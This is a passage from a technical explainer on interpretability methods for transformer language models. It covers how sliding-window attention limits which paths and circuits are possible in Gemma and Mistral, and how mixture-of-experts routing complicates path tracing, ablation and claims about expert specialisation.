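with the softmax taken over the same tokens. Nothing changes in $W_{QK}$ or $W_{OV}$. In the path expansion, the frozen attention pattern $A$ has zeros for every pair of positions more than $w$ tokens apart. The virtual head formed by two local heads, $A^2 A^1$, has zeros beyond $2w$.

Developers use windows to save memory. A global layer must cache the keys and values of the whole context, while a local layer caches only those of the last $w$ tokens. Google DeepMind measured the difference on a model with 2 billion parameters and a context of 32,000 tokens. The cache added 60% to the model's memory when every layer was global, and less than 15% with three local layers for each global one and a 1,024-token window.

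### Which layers are local

Gemma 2 alternates local layers, which have a 4,096-token window, with global layers that cover its full context of 8,192 tokens. Gemma 3 has five local layers, each with a 1,024-token window, for every global layer. It starts with a local layer, so the global layers are 6, 12, 18 and so on, counting from one (Gu, Sie et al., 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*). The 27B model has 62 layers, so it ends with two local ones. Gemma 4 31B keeps the same window but ends with a global layer.

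The first Mistral 7B has no global layers. According to *Sliding-Window Attention*, an explainer by the vendor ZeroEntropy, each of its 32 layers attends to at most 4,096 positions.

| Model | Window | Global layers | Longest run of local layers | Reach of that run | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4,096 | 21 of 42 | 1 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,024 | 10 of 62 | 5 | 5,120 | 128,000 |
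| Gemma 4 31B | 1,024 | 10 of 60 | 5 | 5,120 | 256,000 |
| Mistral 7B (first version) | 4,096 | 0 of 32 | 32 | 131,072 | 8,192 in training |

### How far information can travel

Suppose a document states a fact 20,000 tokens before its end, and the model needs that fact to predict the next word. In a global layer, a head at the last position can attend to the fact directly.

Local layers can move a fact beyond their window only by relaying it. One head copies the fact to a position up to 1,024 tokens later, a head in a later layer copies it up to 1,024 tokens further, and so on. Each layer allows one hop, because heads in the same layer can't read each other's output. A run of five local layers can therefore carry information at most $5 \times 1{,}024 = 5{,}120$ tokens.

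This limit is exact. In Gemma 3 27B, changing a token 6,000 positions back cannot affect the last position's stream before layer 6, so a search for an effect there can skip layers 1 to 5. Through local layers alone, information from the fact 20,000 tokens back would need 20 hops, so it could not arrive before layer 23, the twentieth local layer. All 52 local layers together reach 53,248 tokens, less than half of the context.

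Real relays probably fall far short of these limits. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that stacked windows have an effective reach of about one window, however many layers there are. Each hop dilutes a token's information with that of its neighbours, and the residual connection makes each layer keep most of what was already in the stream. For example, if a position takes a tenth of its updated stream from other positions at every layer, information that travels five hops arrives at a hundred-thousandth of its original strength.

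That argument applies to layers that average broadly. A trained head can put nearly all its attention on one token and write a large vector, so a learned relay is possible. But the heads in the relay would have to copy the fact before the question that makes it relevant appears. They would therefore need to copy everything that might matter later, and the residual stream has limited capacity.

### What the windows predict

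If relays are rare, heads that copy from far back must be in global layers. In Gemma 3 27B, this cuts the candidates from 1,984 heads to 320. Gemma 4 31B also has 320 heads in global layers, and they share only 40 KV heads.

Previous-token heads need to reach back only one token, so they can be in any layer. A long-range induction circuit can therefore have its previous-token head in a local layer, but the induction head has to be in a global one. In Gemma 3, that induction head can be no earlier than layer 6.

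If 20,000 tokens separated "Mary and John went to the store" from "John gave a mango to", the IOI circuit would need at least two global layers, one for the duplicate-token head to reach back to the first "John" and a later one for the name mover to reach back to "Mary". The S-inhibition head moves its signal only a few tokens, so it can be in any layer between those two.

Copying over short distances may work better in local layers, where fewer irrelevant tokens compete for attention. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, model an attention head choosing between one relevant token and $N$ irrelevant ones with random scores. For the head to stay accurate, the relevant token's advantage has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$. By that formula, the advantage must be about 30% larger among 128,000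 tokens than among 1,024. The theorem assumes that the irrelevant scores are independent and normally distributed, which won't be exactly true of real text.

### Where Gemma's induction heads are

Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B-IT*, a page for exploring the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, lists eight top heads. The list comes from HeadVis, a tool for inspecting attention heads that Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built at Anthropic. The heads are presumably ranked by induction score, the first of four measures in the menu.

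Neuronpedia numbers layers from zero, so the global layers are 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, 35, 41, 47, 53 and 59. Seven of the eight heads are in global layers: one each in layers 5, 11, 17, 35 and 59, and two in layer 23. The other head is in layer 8. Only 16% of the model's heads are in global layers, so eight heads picked at random would usually include one or two from those layers. A random pick would include seven or more about once in 50,000 tries.

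This is the best evidence that induction heads tend to be in global layers, but it doesn't show that the window is the reason. Gemma 3's global layers also rotate queries and keys more slowly, which suits induction heads. In a head of size 128, at least 26 of the 64 pairs of dimensions turn by less than 0.3 radians over 1,000 tokens in a global layer, compared with 7 in a local one. This difference could make induction heads more common in global layers even if no text were longer than the window. Neuronpedia now offers HeadVis for 37 models, so extending the check would take little work.

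The evidence from Gemma 2 is more mixed. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) surveyed all 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They predicted each head's output from its average attention between pairs of word types, then ranked the heads by how much their actual output differed from the prediction. They also measured induction scores, the average attention a head gives to the token it should copy when a sequence repeats.

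The strongest induction head of Gemma 2 2B's 208 heads is head 0 of layer 15, with a score of 0.94. Three others are among the top fifteen heads in the ranking: head 3 of layer 17 (0.37), head 4 of layer 22 (0.35) and head 4 of layer 4 (0.33). Adler and colleagues didn't sort heads by layer type, and Google DeepMind doesn't specify whether Gemma 2 starts with a local or a global layer. But the two types alternate, so layers 15 and 17 are one type and layers 4 and 22 are the other, which means the model has induction heads in both. If it starts with a local layer, as Gemma 3 does, its strongest induction head is in a global layer.

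One would expect a mixture here. A 4,096-token window covers half of Gemma 2's context, so a local induction head is useful in most texts. The ranking also used 512-token inputs, in which every head could attend to all earlier tokens. On that ordinary text, the strongest induction head was nearly inactive, and its output was among the six most predictable in the model.

### What happens when the window shrinks

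Wang and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by training models with different windows and comparing their scores. Their models had three local layers for each global one. These are the results for models with 12 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens:

| Local layers | Nine tasks with at most one example | Knowledge questions (MMLU), five examples | School mathematics, eight examples |
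|---|---|---|---|
| None (all global) | 62.7 | 52.4 | 36.7 |
| 4,096-token window | 62.6 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| 2,048-token window | 62.2 | 48.6 | 33.3 |
| 512-token window plus a summary of older tokens | 62.7 | 52.9 | 37.4 |

The 30 local layers, each with a 2,048-token window, could in principle relay information across seven times the length of the context, and the model also had ten global layers. It still lost several points on the tasks whose prompts contain more examples. The method Wang and colleagues propose, which gives each local layer a compressed summary of the tokens outside its window, recovered the loss. They conclude that the number of layers multiplied by the window size is a poor guide to how large a window a model needs.

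The differences are small enough that some may be noise. Among the models with 3 billion parameters, the one with a 1,024-token window scored higher on mathematics (32.9) than the one with a 2,048-token window (29.5). The experiments measured only task scores, so they don't show which heads were missing information.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared versions of the same model that differed only in the number and size of heads in their global layers, with parameter count and cache size essentially the same. The models had three local layers, with 512-token windows, for each global layer. Head size affected how well the models retrieved items from long texts. This is consistent with global heads doing the retrieval, but it doesn't show which heads do it.

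In Google DeepMind's tests, cutting Gemma 2 9B's sliding window from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens after training raised perplexity only from 1.63 to 1.64. But perplexity averages over every token in a text, and nearby words are enough to predict most of them, so a model could lose its ability to copy from 3,000 tokens back with hardly any change in perplexity.

### Why short prompts hide the difference

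Circuit studies mostly use short prompts, and an IOI sentence has fewer than 20 words. When the whole prompt fits inside the window, a local layer uses the same formula as a global one, apart from the rotary settings. An analyst could trace a full IOI circuit in Gemma 3 27B and find the name movers in a local layer, but the experiment would not reveal that these heads stop working once the names are 1,100 tokens back. At that distance the model must use other heads or fail, so it may have different IOI circuits for different distances.

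Local heads can also behave differently in long texts because they lose access to the first token. Many heads put their attention on that token when they have nothing useful to do, a pattern known as an attention sink. Past the first 1,024 tokens, it is outside a local head's window, so the head has to put that attention elsewhere.

The formulas match on short inputs, but the heads may still have learned different jobs. Gu and colleagues found a hint of this in T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder model initialized from Gemma 3's weights. To save computation, they deleted the image tokens that received the least attention. This worked best after layer 5 and much worse after layer 6, the first global layer. Each image takes up only 256 tokens, so the window probably didn't cause the difference. Choosing tokens using the residual stream instead of the attention weights worked better than both attention-based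 methods they tested, at every layer they tried.

Lengthening the prompt isn't enough if it still fits inside the window. Bayram included Gemma 2 9B in the experiments on retrieval heads, but most of the tests that had models generate an answer stopped at 4,096 tokens, the size of Gemma 2's window. Even its local heads could therefore attend to the hidden passphrase.

### The missing experiment

The only direct evidence on where long-range heads are in these models is one list of eight heads and a survey on short texts that didn't separate the two types of layer. Nobody seems to have published a circuit for a windowed model on prompts much longer than its window.

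Testing how attention heads copy across different distances would be fairly simple in Gemma 3 27B. Each prompt would contain a sequence of random tokens, then 100 to 70,000 tokens of ordinary text as filler, then the start of the same sequence again. For every head, the researcher would record how much attention the last position gives to the token it should copy. In local heads, this attention must be zero once that token is outside the window. It is an open question whether the global heads that copy across 20,000 tokens are also the ones that copy across 100.

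To test for relays, the researcher would impose a 1,024-token window on the global layers too. Any copying that survives 3,000 tokens of filler must then come from a relay. Copying across 70,000 tokens would indicate a bug in the code, because 62 layers of 1,024 tokens reach only 63,488. The researcher would also ablate the strongest global heads, with random heads from the same layers as controls, to see which of the strongest heads the model depends on. The same design would work for IOI, with the filler between the two halves of the sentence.

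The experiment needs only the last row of each head's attention pattern, which makes memory less of an obstacle. For 20,000 tokens, that row has 20,000 entries, compared with 400 million in the full pattern.

### Assumption 7 with windows

Assumption 7 is false for the Gemma models and the first Mistral 7B, but it still holds for Llama 3, Qwen3, Pythia and OLMoE. Almost all of the algebra still applies with a sliding window, because the window only removes paths, and an analyst can tell which ones from the model's configuration before running it.

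A circuit traced in Gemma on a short prompt may not generalise to longer ones, because its heads in local layers cannot do the same job when the tokens they attend to fall outside the window. Papers reporting circuits in these models should therefore state which heads are in local layers and how long the prompts were.

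## Tracing a path through mixture-of-experts layers

An analyst can tell from a model's configuration which paths a sliding window removes. A mixture-of-experts layer also removes most of its possible paths, but which ones depends on the text. This breaks assumption 5, that the same weights process every token.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP. Its router selects only a few experts to run on each token, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation. For example, gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion on each token, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 also use this design, according to *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026).

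### The layer in four steps

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard computation. Let $x$ be the residual stream vector that enters the layer at one position.

1. The router holds one vector $r_e$ for each expert $e$ and computes a score $s_e = r_e \cdot x$. Some routers also add a constant.
2. The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. This set, $S$, is the token's route through the layer.
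3. A softmax over the chosen experts turns their scores into weights $g_e$ that add up to one.
4. The chosen experts run, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the stream.

$$g_e = \frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{f \in S} \exp(s_f)}, \qquad m(x) = \sum_{e \in S} g_e\, E_e(x)$$

Each $E_e$ is a gated MLP with its own weights. Some models also have a shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of routing.

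In this example, a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the stream vector is $x = (2, 1)$. The "push" column gives how much each expert's output would raise the logit of "Paris" at full weight.

| Expert | Router vector | Score | Weight | Push | Contribution to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.73 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.27 | +4 | 1.08 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
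| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The layer raises the logit by 1.81 in total. Expert 3 would have lowered it, but its score is just too low.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a variant that applies the softmax to all the experts and then keeps the top $k$ without rescaling. The weights would then be 0.57 and 0.21, and the total 1.41. A higher score for expert 3 would shrink the contributions of experts 1 and 2 even while expert 3 stays off. An analyst has to check which version a model uses.

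### Outputs still add, one term per expert

The layer's output is a sum over experts, so the framework's first step still works. Expert $e$ contributes $g_e\, W_U E_e(x)$ to the logits (up to normalisation), where $g_e$ is the weight the router gives it. The analyst can split this contribution further by neuron after multiplying each neuron's activation by $g_e$, since the same activation writes less when $g_e$ is smaller.

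Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used this kind of split on the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. They traced the influence of individual neurons on 23 short prompts and added it up by expert. In most layers, the eight chosen experts together had less influence than the single shared expert. Among the chosen experts, the top two usually had over half of the influence. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that their method may undercount the influence of the routed experts. If it doesn't, much of what Gemma's mixture-of-experts layers do doesn't involve routing.

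### Where the route causes trouble

A path through an expert exists only for tokens that the router sends there. Qwen3-30B has 48 layers of 128 experts and uses eight per layer for each token, so a token uses 384 of the model's 6,144 experts and has about 1.4 trillion possible routes through each layer. The route depends on context as well as on the token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) shows that a colon takes visibly different routes through Qwen3-30B in a Python type annotation, in a time of day, and when it introduces what follows.

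A small change upstream can also switch an expert on or off. Suppose an earlier head lowers the second coordinate of $x$ from 1 to 0.8. Expert 2's score falls to 0.80, expert 3's rises to 0.92, and expert 3 replaces expert 2. If each expert's own output barely changes, this swap reduces the push on "Paris" from 1.81 to about zero.

The route can't change unless some score moves by more than half the gap between the lowest chosen score and the highest unchosen one. Here that gap is only 0.1. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise notes that an error in predicted router inputs can be harmless for one token but change the experts for another token near the boundary.

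Some evidence on how often this happens is hard to interpret. *Variational Routing* (2026) added random noise to the residual stream of Granite-MoE-3B, a small IBM model, one layer at a time, and describes the model's routing as brittle. But at the largest setting, the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation equal to 5% of the whole vector's average length. In a stream of 1,000 dimensions, that makes the noise about 1.6 times as long as the vector, which is a large perturbation. The smallest setting, 0.1%, is a fairer test.

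Gradients give no warning of a switch. Yoon and colleagues derive how the loss $C$ responds to an expert's score:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_e} = g_e\, \nabla_m C \cdot \left(E_e(x) - m(x)\right) \;\text{ if } e \in S, \qquad 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

In the example, the gradient for expert 3 is exactly zero, although raising its score by 0.11 would eliminate the effect on "Paris". Gradient-based attribution methods also miss such effects.

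An analyst who removes an expert must also decide what the remaining experts do. Here are three ways to remove expert 2 from the example.

| What the other experts do | Weights | Push on "Paris" | Apparent effect of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | expert 1: 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| The remaining weights grow to add up to one | expert 1: 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| The router picks the next expert | expert 1: 0.75, expert 3: 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.81 |

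All three are reasonable ablations, and the largest effect is more than twice the smallest. The problem also spreads to later layers, whose routers read the altered stream. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in editing facts by changing experts' weights. It measures how much the route changes by dividing the number of experts common to the old and new routes by the number that appear in either. Swapping one expert out of eight gives 7/9, or 0.78.

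### The router and the QK circuit

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router selects which experts run and the experts' weights supply the content, much as a head's QK circuit selects positions and its OV circuit determines what they contribute. The router's scores also resemble attention scores, with the stream vector as the query and each $r_e$ as a key, except that these keys don't depend on the text.

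The router reads the residual stream linearly, so its weights alone determine which part of the stream can affect routing. Ye and colleagues split the stream into the span of the router vectors and its orthogonal complement, which cannot affect which experts that layer chooses. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and a 2,048-dimensional stream, so each router reads at most 64 dimensions, about 3% of the stream. If an earlier head writes entirely outside those dimensions, it can change what the experts compute but not which ones run. The product of the router matrix and the head's $W_{OV}$ measures the connection between the head and the router, just as $W_{QK}^2 W_{OV}^1$ does for two heads.

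Each router needs its own analysis. In six models, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each token's top expert. Classifiers using the part of the residual stream that a router reads predicted that router's choice about 99% of the time, but the next layer's choice only about 35% of the time. Classifiers using the part the router does not read predicted the next layer's choice 65% to 75% of the time.

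The comparison with the QK circuit fails in three ways. First, a router moves no information between positions, so a path from one token to another still needs an attention head, and it passes through the experts the router picked at each position along the way. Second, softmax gives some attention to every position a head can see, whereas Qwen3-30B's router gives zero weight to every expert outside the top eight. Third, the OV circuit is a fixed matrix, so freezing the attention pattern makes a head linear, but freezing the routing leaves each expert nonlinear because of its gates.

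### Holding the route fixed, or changing it

The simplest way to trace a path is to run the model once on a text, record which experts the router chooses and the weights it gives them, and treat both as constants. The layer then behaves like an ordinary gated MLP whose neurons come from the chosen experts, so every method for gated MLPs applies. If the gates inside the experts are also frozen, path expansion is exact for that text.

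Fixing the route hides every component that acts by changing it. In the example, the earlier head lowered the push on "Paris" by 1.8, but a fixed-route analysis would attribute almost no effect to that head. Attribution graphs have the same limit because they freeze the attention patterns, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. A milder version fixes the set of experts but lets their routing weights respond, which captures gradual changes but misses switches between experts.

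Studying the router separately can fill part of the gap. Lasy and colleagues predicted gpt-oss-20b's routes from sparse autoencoder features with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. That is accurate enough to suggest why an expert ran, but not to replace the router.

An analyst can also intervene directly on the router, as Yoon and colleagues did in Qwen3-30B using the model's own correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they tried 32 alternative routes in one layer, each made up of eight experts drawn at random from the 32 highest-scoring ones, and recorded the probability of the actual next token.

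In the last layer, the route made practically no difference for the 79% of tokens that were easy, meaning the alternative routes gave them an average probability above 0.9. For the hardest 7%, where that average was 0.5 or less, the model's own route gave the right token a probability of 0.40, and the best of the 33 routes gave it 0.61. That comparison favors the alternatives, because the best route is picked after seeing the answer. The rank of the model's own route is more informative. It was in the top ten for 37% of these tokens, compared with 30% expected by chance, so on hard tokens the router did barely better than picking at random from its own shortlist.

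An analyst who tests routes only on easy prompts will conclude that routing doesn't matter. A cleaner design would separate the router's input from the experts' input. One run would give the router the residual stream from the original text and the experts the stream from an altered text, and another would do the reverse. The two runs would show whether an upstream change acts through the choice of experts or through what they compute, much as patching keys and values separately does for an attention head.

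### One expert in Qwen3-30B and a pair in Mixtral

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of single experts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They applied the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-30B and to Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two. The score for each fact is the difference between the logits of a true answer and a false one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". For each model, they chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts and tested them on 128 others.

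They began by restoring the original output of a whole mixture-of-experts layer at the last token of the noised prompt. After picking the layer that recovered the most, they restored one expert at a time by adding

$$\delta_e = g_e E_e(x)\big|_{\text{original}} - g_e E_e(x)\big|_{\text{noised}}$$

to the layer's noised output. An expert that the router didn't choose in a run counts as zero in that run. Nothing else in the layer changes, as in the first row of the ablation table.

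| | Qwen3-30B, layer 44 | Mixtral, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from restoring the whole layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Gain from restoring the selected expert | 0.46 (expert 69) | 0.10 (expert 6) |
| Selected expert's gain minus that of other chosen experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3-30B, expert 69 accounts for 51% of the layer's effect. Lu and colleagues selected the same expert with all 25 combinations of data split and selection threshold. Restoring its output from a different fact didn't help (−0.03), so the expert carries something about the particular fact. Part of its advantage over an expert with a similar router weight comes from the size of its patch. The advantage fell from 0.46 to 0.19 when they scaled both patches to the same length.

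The effect is also small compared with the damage. The noise lowered the score by 5.7 on average, and restoring layer 44 recovered about 16% of that loss, while restoring expert 69 recovered about 8%. Restoring the expert never made the true answer the model's first choice. Lu and colleagues intervened only at the prompt's last token, but Meng and colleagues found that the lookup itself happens at the subject's last token, in earlier layers, so expert 69 may be passing on a fact that other experts retrieved.

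Mixtral's selected expert did worse than the other expert chosen with it, so the effect should be attributed to the pair. Lu and colleagues support this by showing that the pair outperforms random pairs drawn from all eight experts by 0.30. That test is easy to pass because the patch is exactly zero for any expert that neither run used. In a fairer comparison, limited to experts used in at least one of the two runs, the original pair still outperforms random pairs by 0.18.

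That comparison was possible in the 70 of 128 cases where the noise had changed Mixtral's route. So corrupting a name switched at least one of the two experts at a single layer and position more than half the time. Because the patches keep the noised route and the original route's contributions separate from any rerouting, the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the switch.

### OLMoE and OLMo during training

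Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, studied whether routing changes how a model learns to store facts. They compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory, at checkpoints throughout training, using 906 facts and associations such as the capitals of countries. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output, multiplied by its expert's weight, to the residual stream raises the log-probability of the right answer.

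In OLMoE, the 1% of neurons that gained the most importance between checkpoints accounted for 49% of the total gain, compared with 26% in OLMo. The top neurons also stayed the same for longer in OLMoE, where the overlap between the top 1% at successive checkpoints reached 44% by the end of training, while in OLMo it fell to 5%. The researchers then removed the most important parts and measured how much less often the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

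| Removed | Drop in OLMoE | Drop in OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Top head | 0.06% | 16% |
| Top 10 heads | 9% | 50% |
| Top 1% of MLP neurons | 35% | 96% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that routing gives a model a stable core and spreads knowledge more widely, but their neuron results are weaker than they look. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so 1% of all its neurons equals 8% of the number that run. Neurons in unchosen experts score zero, which would produce some concentration by itself. Some of the 1% that they removed may also have been inactive on any given fact, which would make the ablation milder.

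The head results don't have this problem, since routing doesn't affect which heads run. Removing ten heads harmed OLMoE less than OLMo, even though ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's 256 and only 1% of OLMo's 1,024. It remains unclear whether routing is the cause, because OLMoE also has half as many layers and was trained on twice as many tokens, with more code and mathematics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data.

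### Transcoders for gpt-oss-20b

Another option is to replace the whole layer, router included, with a transcoder. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), offers one for gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and uses four per token. In this cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic introduced this design in *Circuit Tracing*.

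With a single transcoder for the whole mixture-of-experts layer, the analyst works with one dictionary instead of 32 small MLPs and doesn't have to trace a route through the experts. A feature can be active on two tokens that went through different experts. But the analyst can no longer tell from a feature whether its effect comes from the router's choice of expert or from the expert's computation. If an earlier MLP writes something that makes a later router pick a particular expert, the real mechanism has at least two steps, and the transcoder may represent it as one.

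*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders replaced multi-step circuits with sums of single steps that produced the same behaviour. The toy model had no experts, but a routing decision seems like the kind of intermediate step that could disappear in this way. The library's documentation lists the gpt-oss-20b transcoder without accuracy figures.

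Shabalin and Piotrowski trained single-layer transcoders on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B, which has 256 experts and one shared expert. The layer has 131,584 neurons, about half the size of a typical transcoder's dictionary, so a perfect transcoder could copy them, but theirs mostly did not. About 16% of its features matched a single neuron, and only 26% of the neurons had a matching feature. Initializing the transcoder from the neurons raised the share of neurons with a matching feature to 44%. For models with this many neurons, they doubt that a transcoder adds much unless its dictionary is far larger than the layer.

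### Assumption 5 with a router

Assumption 5 is false for every mixture-of-experts model, though a shared expert, where there is one, still processes every token. The failure of this assumption matters little when we analyze a single text. The experts' outputs are added together, and if we hold the routing fixed as recorded, the layer acts as an ordinary MLP. The expansion then has one term for each chosen expert.

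Generalising from that text is harder because a circuit that includes an expert applies only where the router picks that expert. Expert 69 ran on 116 of the 128 test facts, and any claim about an expert should include a count like that. It should also state which kind of ablation supports it, because the three kinds in the worked example give very different results. Lu and colleagues held the route fixed throughout. Repeating their experiment with rerouting allowed would show whether an expert that matters on the recorded route still matters when another can replace it.

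## What a single expert does

Expert 69 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B supplied half of its layer's effect on recalled facts, so an analyst could draw it as one part of a circuit, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues did with the name-mover heads in IOI. The label "name mover" is useful because those heads do the same job in every IOI sentence. An analyst could likewise describe an expert once and reuse the description if the expert does one job, but if it does many unrelated jobs, its role in one circuit is a poor guide to its role in the next.

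*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) points to growing evidence that experts are convenient modular units, but their size gives some reason for doubt. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) lists 768 neurons per expert in Qwen3-30B, 1,024 in OLMoE and 14,336 in Mixtral. A Mixtral expert is bigger than a whole MLP layer of the dense model OLMo-7B, and few people would expect one description to fit a whole MLP layer.

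### Four accounts

| Account | What sends a token to the expert | What the expert writes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the subject of the text, such as biology or law | material on that subject |
| Token | the token itself or its grammatical role, whatever the subject | whatever tends to follow such tokens |
| Task | any text that calls for one narrow operation | the result of that operation, such as a closing bracket |
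| Assortment | any of several unrelated features | several unrelated things |

Herbst and colleagues attribute the subject account to the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, and the token account to those of Mixtral and OpenMoE. They themselves argue for the task account. Lasy and colleagues argue for the assortment account, which they call the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis.

An expert can receive very different kinds of text under both the task and assortment accounts, but it does the same thing with all of them only under the task account.

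### Few experts belong to one subject

The idea that experts specialize by subject is the easiest to test. Lasy and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a public text collection that includes GitHub code and scientific papers. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from each part by that part's share of the whole collection. An expert for scientific papers would score far above one on papers and near zero elsewhere. In all three layers they tested, the scores clustered tightly around one, although a few experts leaned strongly towards code or papers.

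Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, got a result that seems to conflict with this one. In five models, a passage of mathematics and a passage of general web text differed more in which experts they used than two passages from the same collection did. Both results can be right, since a passage's subject can change how often each expert runs without any expert being reserved for that subject.

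They explain the pattern by the router being linear. The scores that expert $e$ gives two tokens with stream vectors $x$ and $y$ satisfy

$$|s_e(x) - s_e(y)| \le |r_e|\,|x - y|$$

so similar vectors must get similar scores. Nothing forces different vectors to get different scores, which leaves room for unrelated texts to share an expert.

The link between experts and subject matter is weaker still at the level of individual problems. The same researchers took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 math competition problems and compared which experts three mixture-of-experts models used most on each solution. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, as did one model's solutions to two different problems. The router's choice of experts seems to depend as much on how a solution is written as on which problem it solves.

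Some experts are also heavily used whatever the subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on exam questions from nine subject areas. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the routing weight in every subject. But they measured the weights at the last token of each question, so if every question ends in the same words, such as "Answer:", some of the overlap comes from those words. Suppressing the heavily used experts in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not suppress random experts for comparison, so suppressing other experts might do similar damage.

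### Fewer shared dimensions in toy models

Other researchers have studied whether sparse routing makes the inside of an expert easier to interpret. A dense network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. This is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere with each other.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, measured superposition in toy networks. The input is a list of numbers, mostly zero, each standing for one feature. An expert squeezes the list into $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild it:

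$$\hat x = \text{ReLU}\left(W^T W x + b\right)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction the expert uses to represent feature $i$, and features $i$ and $j$ interfere if $W_i \cdot W_j$ is not zero. A stored feature has a column of length close to one, so the sum of the squared lengths, divided by the number of dimensions $m$, is roughly the number of features per dimension. If this number is above one, features must share dimensions.

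With 100 features, each network had 20 dimensions in total, which the dense network kept together and the others split among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts had fewer. This makes sense because features stored in different experts can't interfere.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the fall to sparser routing, in which a smaller share of the experts runs. But that share was nearly constant in this comparison (25%, 20% and 25%), so the comparison tests the effect of the number of experts instead. They varied the share in other experiments, but those used only two or three features.

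Their measure may also be flawed. It averages over experts, then divides by the number that run on each input (1, 2 and 5 in these networks). They describe the weights in that average both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average routing weight. Routing weights already add up to one, so if they used those, the division alone would lower the figure more for networks that run more experts, which matches the order they report.

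The dense network also reconstructed its input better than any of the others. A network that stores fewer features has less need to share dimensions among them, so the other networks' cleaner representations may be partly due to lower capacity.

The toy experts weren't reliably specialised either. Across 100 networks of ten experts each, with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts did not store a single feature without interference. When Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's starting weights to assign particular features to each expert, that number fell to 335.

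### Cleaner neurons in real models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. They chose 58 concepts that are easy to check, such as whether a token is a verb, part of a function call or inside a fraction. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept, and trained simple classifiers called probes to detect it from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is probably devoted to the concept.

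The results for each concept come from the best probe in any layer and, in the mixture-of-experts models, any expert. A probe on one expert neuron often did nearly as well as a probe on 64, while probes on one neuron did much worse in the dense models. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters on each token. Mixtral's neurons were less clean than those of Qwen3-30B. Mixtral runs a quarter of its experts on each token, and Qwen3-30B runs a sixteenth.

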